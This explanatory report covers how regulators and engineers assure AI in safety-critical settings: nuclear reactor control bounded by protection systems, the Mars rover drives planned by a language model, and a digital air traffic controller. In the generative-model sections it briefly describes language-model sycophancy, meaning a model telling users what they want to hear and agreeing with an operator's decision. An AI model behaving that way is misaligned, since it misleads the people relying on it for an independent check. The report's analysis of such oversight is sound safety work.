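In the UK, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) limits the claim a plant's operator may make for a single computer-based safety system to a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, which it gives as the best figure that anyone can currently justify. ONR cites a design guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency among its sources for this limit, and leaves open whether better software engineering might one day support a lower figure. Without a special justification, the operator has to assume that a computer-based system fails on about three demands in ten.

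ONR divides systems into three classes, with class 1 the most important for safety. The last two columns show how much statistical testing would be needed to support each limit if each test lasted five minutes.

| Class | Best claim per demand | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 3 | 10⁻² | 460 | 38 hours |

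Testing a claim of 10⁻⁶ on one rig would take 44 years, but parallel testing could shorten this. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a model that runs the software on simulated hardware, which might allow very many tests at once. The list of events would then become the main source of doubt.

Tests are only part of the evidence. ONR wants proof of good engineering throughout development, followed by an independent examination of the finished product. If that examination finds many faults, the operator has to have the faults corrected and also reassess how the supplier produced the software. When several systems protect against the same serious accident and one uses computers, ONR expects another to work without them.

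Engineers could run the same 46,000 tests on a trained network that no longer changes, because the formula does not depend on how the software was developed. The other evidence would be much harder to supply. For class 1 systems, ONR expects analysts to search the source code for faults, but a network's faults lie in its weights. Littlewood and colleagues advised against neural networks for high-integrity systems in 1998, because they can behave unpredictably and their recommendations are hard to check.

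### What three regulators say about AI

CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out principles shared by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States. The paper was the first collaboration of its kind, according to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024). The principles are neither requirements nor official guidance, and one regulator may reject a use that another accepts.

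The regulators ask how much harm an error could do and whether a person has time to check the output before it takes effect. The table applies these questions to five uses.

| Use | Possible result of an error | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching plant documents | An engineer relies on an outdated procedure | Reading the original and checking its date |
| Predicting turbine maintenance | The turbine fails and the reactor trips | Inspections, then the protection system |
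| Planning maintenance of safety equipment | A hidden fault disables protection | A thorough check before anyone acts |
| Advising control room operators | An operator takes the wrong action | Separate instruments, if there is time |
| Controlling the reactor | Power or pressure leaves the permitted range | Fixed limits and the protection system |

The regulators do not rule out any of these uses. They give developers more freedom where an error has little effect on safety, and consider AI "very challenging to justify" where an error could have very severe consequences. They also accept that the benefits of AI may justify the risk of a tolerable error. For example, a robot that uses machine learning to handle radioactive material in a sealed box could occasionally damage the box, but it would spare workers a radiation dose. In every case, the regulators want the simplest technology that does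 the job, which may not be AI.

When they wrote, no specific standards existed for an operator's assistant in the control room. They would expect the plant to apply the existing rules for control rooms and software, identify what those rules do not cover, and add safeguards for the gaps.

They also state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. This is fair for a network that processes camera images or keeps learning in service, but too strong for a fixed network with a few numerical inputs and a known set of demands. The test used at Sizewell B would bound the failure probability of such a fixed network as well.

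The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held a workshop in September 2024 on whether its existing rules fit AI. It wanted to prepare for safety reviews of future applications, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. The NRC planned a sixth workshop in the series on its AI strategy, its internal use of AI and the industry's projects.

*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) describes more recent developments. The NRC's Part 53 rulemaking for new kinds of reactor provides for plants that depend less on operators and more on built-in automation. It does not focus on software, but it affects how much an automatic system may do alone. In the UK, ONR has moved towards sandboxing, in which developers try out AI in a restricted setting. Valiaveedu describes the nuclear industry's use of advanced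 digital systems as sparse so far, but the use of digital twins is spreading. These computer models of machines help engineers plan preventive maintenance.

### A learned controller within fixed limits

Developers of small reactors are particularly interested in autonomous control because a small plant sells less electricity to pay for its staff. Valiaveedu proposes letting an AI system run such a plant while conventional systems, including the reactor protection system, stand by to take over. He calls these conventional systems "Guardian Angels".

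A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how this limits the damage. A neural network moves the control rods to match the reactor's power to demand. A conventional circuit limits the speed of the rods, so that power can rise by at most one percentage point per second. The protection system has its own sensors and trips the reactor at 110% of full power. It needs one second to react, and the falling rods need another two seconds to stop the rise. The highest possible power is therefore

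110% + 3 × 1% = 113%.

If the fuel can withstand 118%, no command from the network can damage it by raising the total power. Engineers can establish this without analysing the network's internal workings. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same approach for conventional control systems, in which analysts assume the worst outputs the system could produce and check that the protection system can handle them.

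The limit on rod speed is essential. If the rods could move five times as fast, power would reach 125% before the trip took effect. The circuit must also be independent of the network. If the network set its own speed limit, or if the plant switched to the conventional system only when the network reported low confidence, an error in the network could disable the safeguard.

The calculation also covers only total power. With an unusual arrangement of rods, one part of the core can overheat while the total stays below 100%. Engineers therefore have to examine every arrangement the network could produce, or restrict the network to a few they have already analysed.

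### How errors get past the separation

Even a perfectly bounded controller affects safety through the number of trips it causes. The expected number of accidents per year is

demands per year × probability of failure on demand.

If a protection system faces one demand a year and has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing on each demand, it fails on average once in 10,000 years. If a poor controller causes ten demands a year, the protection system fails on average once in 1,000 years. The operator cannot make up for this by claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for the protection computer, because ONR accepts no claim below 10⁻⁴.

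A program that nobody regards as important for safety may cause the protection system to act more often. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns, and each one trips the reactor, which requires the protection system to act.

For a controller, the extra risk can be quite small. ONR asks for a special justification only if the operator claims that a control system fails less than 0.3 times a year. If a plant already has one demand a year on its protection system, and a learned controller adds one about every three years, the expected number of accidents rises by 30%. By the 3/*n* rule, ten years of operation without such a failure support a rate of at most 0.3 a year at 95% confidence. Separation therefore lets the operator rely on a claim that a single plant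 can test within a decade, instead of a claim about the network that nobody could test.

This calculation assumes that the protection system handles the new demands as well as the old ones. Suppose it always fails in one sequence of events, which makes up one demand in 100,000 under conventional control. A test with 46,000 demands would have a 63% chance of missing the fault, which would rarely cause a failure under that control. But if a learned controller produces this sequence in one demand out of 100, the probability of failure per demand rises to 1%, although nobody has changed the protection system. Engineers would have to add the controller's own errors to the list of events and repeat the test.

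The same network might also run many small reactors. If one error trips ten 100 MW reactors at once, the grid loses 1,000 MW. In the worst case, this contributes to a blackout when the reactors need outside power for their cooling pumps.

Operators can also override protection that works correctly. In the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators throttled them because a misleading water level made them think the reactor had too much water. A machine-learning adviser could mislead operators in the same way, even if it had no connection to the protection system. Littlewood and colleagues therefore want operators to have a way to check computer advice before acting on it.

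Such checks depend on the operators' knowledge of the plant. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and usually notice when an instrument behaves oddly. The three regulators warn that operators cannot do this with a network whose reasoning is hidden, and may come to rely on it too much.

The argument for separation is weakest when control and protection share information. Suppose both use the same pressure sensors, and once in 1,000 years all the sensors read too low. The controller raises the pressure to correct the reading, and the protection system does not detect the excess pressure. The accident rate is therefore one in 1,000 years, because the event that creates the demand also disables the protection. Multiplying 10⁻³ demands a year by a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would wrongly give one accident in ten million years. Valiaveedu likewise argues that analysts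 should treat an AI failure as dependent on other failures.

Separate sensors remove this fault, but the two systems can still depend on the same maintenance. If a learned program schedules recalibration of the protection sensors and wrongly predicts that they will rarely drift, it might postpone the work on all four channels at once, even though no wire connects it to them. If the sensors then drift in the same direction, their readings still agree and nobody notices. A plant can avoid this by recalibrating one channel at a time on a fixed schedule, whatever the program recommends, so that drift shows up as a difference between the channels.

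## Generative models as planners and advisers

Nuclear engineers can list every measurement that a learned reactor controller receives and every command it may send. By contrast, a large language model accepts almost any text, and many also accept images. It can return a route, a program or advice. Such models are foundation models, which have billions of parameters, learn from very large datasets and serve many purposes. They come without a narrow specification or a fixed ODD, so anyone who uses one in a safety-critical system has to supply both.

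The National Academies judged, based on what was known at the end of 2024, that the performance of these models "falls short of safety standards". The models and their training data are so large that it is virtually impossible to trace an output to its causes. Language models also generate false statements (hallucination) and tend to say what the user seems to want to hear (sycophancy). The committee did see a use for them in translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications. Models have improved since then, but better answers are no easier to trace to their causes. A later test on Mars shows how engineers can use such a model without relying on it for safety.

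### How a language model planned two drives on Mars

NASA reports that its Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later on routes generated by a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, used Anthropic's Claude models. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live. Human planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions.

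NASA's account and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the following sequence:

1. JPL's engineers gave the model images from an orbiting camera, slope data and information from years of rover driving.
2. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path with waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. It then assessed its route and revised it.
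3. The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a computer replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. This tested whether the commands suited the rover's software and predicted its positions and any hazards.
4. The engineers reviewed the plan and made minor changes. Pictures taken on the ground, which the model had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so they split the route more finely there.
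5. The rover received the plan and drove, using its own cameras to examine the ground ahead.

NASA also states that the model planned the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same images as they do, but both claims are overstated. The model did not have the ground pictures that human planners use. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* says that the rover's drivers used such pictures to determine the first stretch on 10 December themselves. The map also marks "keep-in zones", and the rover's self-driving software may choose routes only inside them.

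### Which check protects the rover

The model's revision of its own route is a weak check because it relies on the same images and network. The simulation can find commands that the rover cannot carry out, but it omits any rock missing from the terrain data. An orbital map that JPL sent to the rover that month has pixels 50 centimetres wide, so a 40-centimetre rock can fit inside a single pixel.

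For rocks and steep slopes, the safety claim therefore depends mainly on the rover's hazard avoidance software, which measures the ground shortly before the wheels reach it. It builds a height map from pairs of images and compares possible paths. NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows these paths for the second drive, and the planners use the display to understand why the rover chose its path.

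The protection works only when it is switched on. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists the distance driven in each mode up to 11 December 2025. The rover could steer around obstacles by itself for about 75% of that distance. For another 23%, it followed the path from Earth and ignored any onboard image processing. The paper states that the rover did over 90% of its driving autonomously, but this figure apparently includes stretches where it analysed the terrain without acting on the result. NASA's map and animation show that the rover chose its own path on at least part of the second drive.

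Loose soil is harder to detect. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) points out that terrain can have a passable shape and still make the wheels slip badly. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, human planners considered one slope of 15 to 20 degrees simple because it was moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The wheels had very little grip, and many drives stopped early. A language model that judges terrain by slope and appearance could easily make the same mistake, and a check of the ground's shape would not correct it, so this would be a common-cause failure.

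The rover does measure slip once it is moving:

slip = (distance between the positions estimated from the wheels and from the cameras) / (distance according to the wheels).

If a rover's wheels turn far enough to travel 10 metres but its cameras show that it moved only 4 metres in the same direction, slip is 60%. The rover stops when slip exceeds a limit. Standing still is a safe state, provided the wheels have not already sunk in. The Spirit rover drove into soft sand in 2009 and never got out.

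The camera measurement has succeeded 99.83% of the time, but 42% of its failures occurred on one featureless 75-metre stretch, less than 0.2% of the total distance. For the third drive there, the planners disabled the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. This decision required knowledge of both the site, where the ground was firm, and the rover, which could free itself after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

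Chiu and colleagues propose a specialised network, trained on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving, that predicts slip from images. For each part of an image, it estimates a low, middle and high value of slip (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles). The risk score is the larger of the middle value and the difference between the high and low values. If the three values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.6, and the planner avoids the spot because the prediction is uncertain. The researchers added this network to the existing hazard avoidance on a replica rover on Earth.

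On data from Mars, the network reached an F1 score of 0.758, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms. If both were equally common, the network would miss about a quarter of the difficult terrain. This is far from proof of safety, but engineers can compare each prediction with the slip the rover measured. They cannot check a language model's route this way, because there is no single correct route to compare it with.

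### What two successful drives establish

The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route for a real rover and that JPL's checks can accommodate it. They provide almost no information about how often such a route would fail. With two successes in two trials, the equation behind the 3/*n* rule becomes (1 − *p*)² = 0.05, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 78%.

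Even this bound applies to the whole chain, because the engineers corrected the plan and the rover could have steered around obstacles that the plan had missed. A successful drive therefore does not prove that the original route was safe. On 10 December the actual path closely matched the planned one, which suggests the rover needed few detours, but a much cruder plan might have done as well on easy ground.

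JPL could learn more without driving by having the model plan routes for many sites, mixing them with routes planned by people, and asking experienced planners to mark dangerous errors without knowing which routes are the model's. If sixty independent routes from the model had no such error, this would support an estimate that fewer than 5% of its routes contain one, counting only errors the planners can recognise.

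The benefit is also uncertain. The engineers estimated that the model would halve planning time, according to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Faster planning would help the team, which lost 25 people, more than half its members, between September 2024 and December 2025 and could replace only 40% of them. But a smaller team also has fewer people to find the model's mistakes.

Planning by language model has apparently not become routine. In October 2026, NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* still described the rover as driving between "waypoints selected by rover planners on Earth". Perseverance had by then driven 45.22 kilometres, of which the two December drives made up 1%.

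### Why the model itself is hard to certify

European aviation regulators want documented training data and a frozen network, but a company that buys access to a general-purpose model usually controls neither. The supplier decides when to replace the model, and evidence collected with one version may not apply to the next. Neither NASA nor Anthropic names the version that planned the drives, so outsiders could not repeat the test even if they had the same images.

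Unknown training data also make good test results harder to interpret. JPL publishes many of its images and routes, so a model that plans an old drive well may have learned from an account of that drive. The December routes were a fairer test because the rover had not yet driven them. Buyers also cannot search the data for gaps, such as a lack of steep sandy slopes. The draft industry standard for aviation covers only learning from labelled examples, which excludes most of a language model's training.

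A language model can also produce different routes from the same request, because it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Engineers can still estimate the average failure rate, because the 3/*n* rule works for random failures too, but individual faults are harder to find. If a particular scene leads to a dangerous route in one attempt out of 20, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the fault. Engineers would need 59 attempts at that scene for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and another 59 after a correction for similar evidence that it had gone. Always picking the most probable text reduces the variation, but a slightly different wording of the request can still change the answer.

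### Checking the plan instead

JPL avoided much of this difficulty by checking the finished route. A 246-metre route has about 2,460 positions at 10-centimetre intervals, and a simple program can compare each with the slope limit, the known rocks and the keep-in zones, whether a person or a model planned the route. To assure the model, engineers would have to show that it plans safely for every site it might be given. Grid operators who simulate a switching action before carrying it out also benefit from checking a specific action instead of having to assure the model that proposed it.

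The check can be simpler than the planner because it only has to recognise a safe plan and is allowed to reject some good ones. It still has to cover the right hazards. A check that does not account for soil will approve a smooth route into loose sand, even if it examines all 2,460 positions.

Repeated attempts can weaken a check as well. It is tempting to let the model produce new routes until one passes. Suppose that a site has no safe route and that the check wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe route passes in 100 attempts is

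1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A limit on the number of attempts, after which a person takes over, keeps this risk small.

Advice in words is harder to check than a route because it can mislead by leaving something out. If a language model is sycophantic, it also tends to agree when an operator asks it to confirm a decision, so its answer is not an independent second opinion. Operators could reduce this effect by asking for the model's assessment before they reveal their own.

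### A digital air traffic controller

People can examine a Mars rover's next route while the rover waits, but air traffic controllers have to assess a proposed change of course while the aircraft keep moving. Suppose two airliners are flying head-on towards each other, each at 450 knots, and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If they are 60 nautical miles apart when the software proposes a change of course, the controller has less than four minutes to assess the proposal, instruct a pilot and see the aircraft respond.

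DLR studied this kind of teamwork in its LOKI project, which ran from April 2022 to March 2026. The project's main product was DIRC, a digital controller that can take over certain tasks and agrees with the human controller on who does what. DIRC raises the same question as generative models about how a person can supervise software that proposes and acts, though DLR does not describe it as a generative model. It would probably be a Level 2 system on EASA's scale.

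Staff shortages are the main motive for using AI in air traffic control. *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Digital Air Traffic Controller”* (Engel, Jung and Wozny, 2025) puts the annual cost to airlines of delays from air traffic control constraints in Europe at around €1.9 billion. Two controllers usually share a sector of airspace. According to DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, DIRC is meant to let one controller manage a sector alone, and European controllers took part in the validation exercises.

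Six DLR institutes worked with the German and Austrian air traffic control organisations, EASA, the international controllers' federation and others. Bruder (2024), the project's scientific lead, describes a design process guided by users' requirements, with workshops in 2023 and 2024 to evaluate DIRC against them. DLR's *LOKI* explains that the researchers combined trials in realistic simulators with laboratory experiments.

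In simulations, the human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). The project also found that users' trust depends not only on performance but also on clear information about what the system can and cannot do, suitable training, and a gradual introduction of new functions.

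The 25% measures capacity, not safety. DLR's announcement gives neither the number of controllers nor how often a person noticed a mistake by DIRC. Supervision also becomes harder as traffic grows. Sixteen aircraft form 120 pairs that could come into conflict, while twenty aircraft, 25% more, form 190. One person who replaces two cannot check every pair and also every action of the software. If DIRC handles some pairs alone, no person checks that work.

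A conventional program could check each instruction by projecting the aircraft's path and comparing it with the other 19. This takes a fraction of a second, but the result depends on correct positions, the wind forecast and pilots following instructions. *Situation Awareness and Measurement of Complexity for a Digital Controller* (Gerdes, Bruder and Jameel, 2024) notes that the digital controller needs the same understanding of the traffic as its human partner. Shared understanding makes cooperation easier, but if both rely on the same faulty radar track, neither is likely to notice the other's error.

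LOKI also produced an assistant that helps pilots choose another route or airport when time is short. A crew can quickly check whether a suggested airport has good weather and a long enough runway. Checking whether the assistant overlooked a better airport takes longer, because the crew would have to compare the alternatives itself, and the assistant was meant to save that time.
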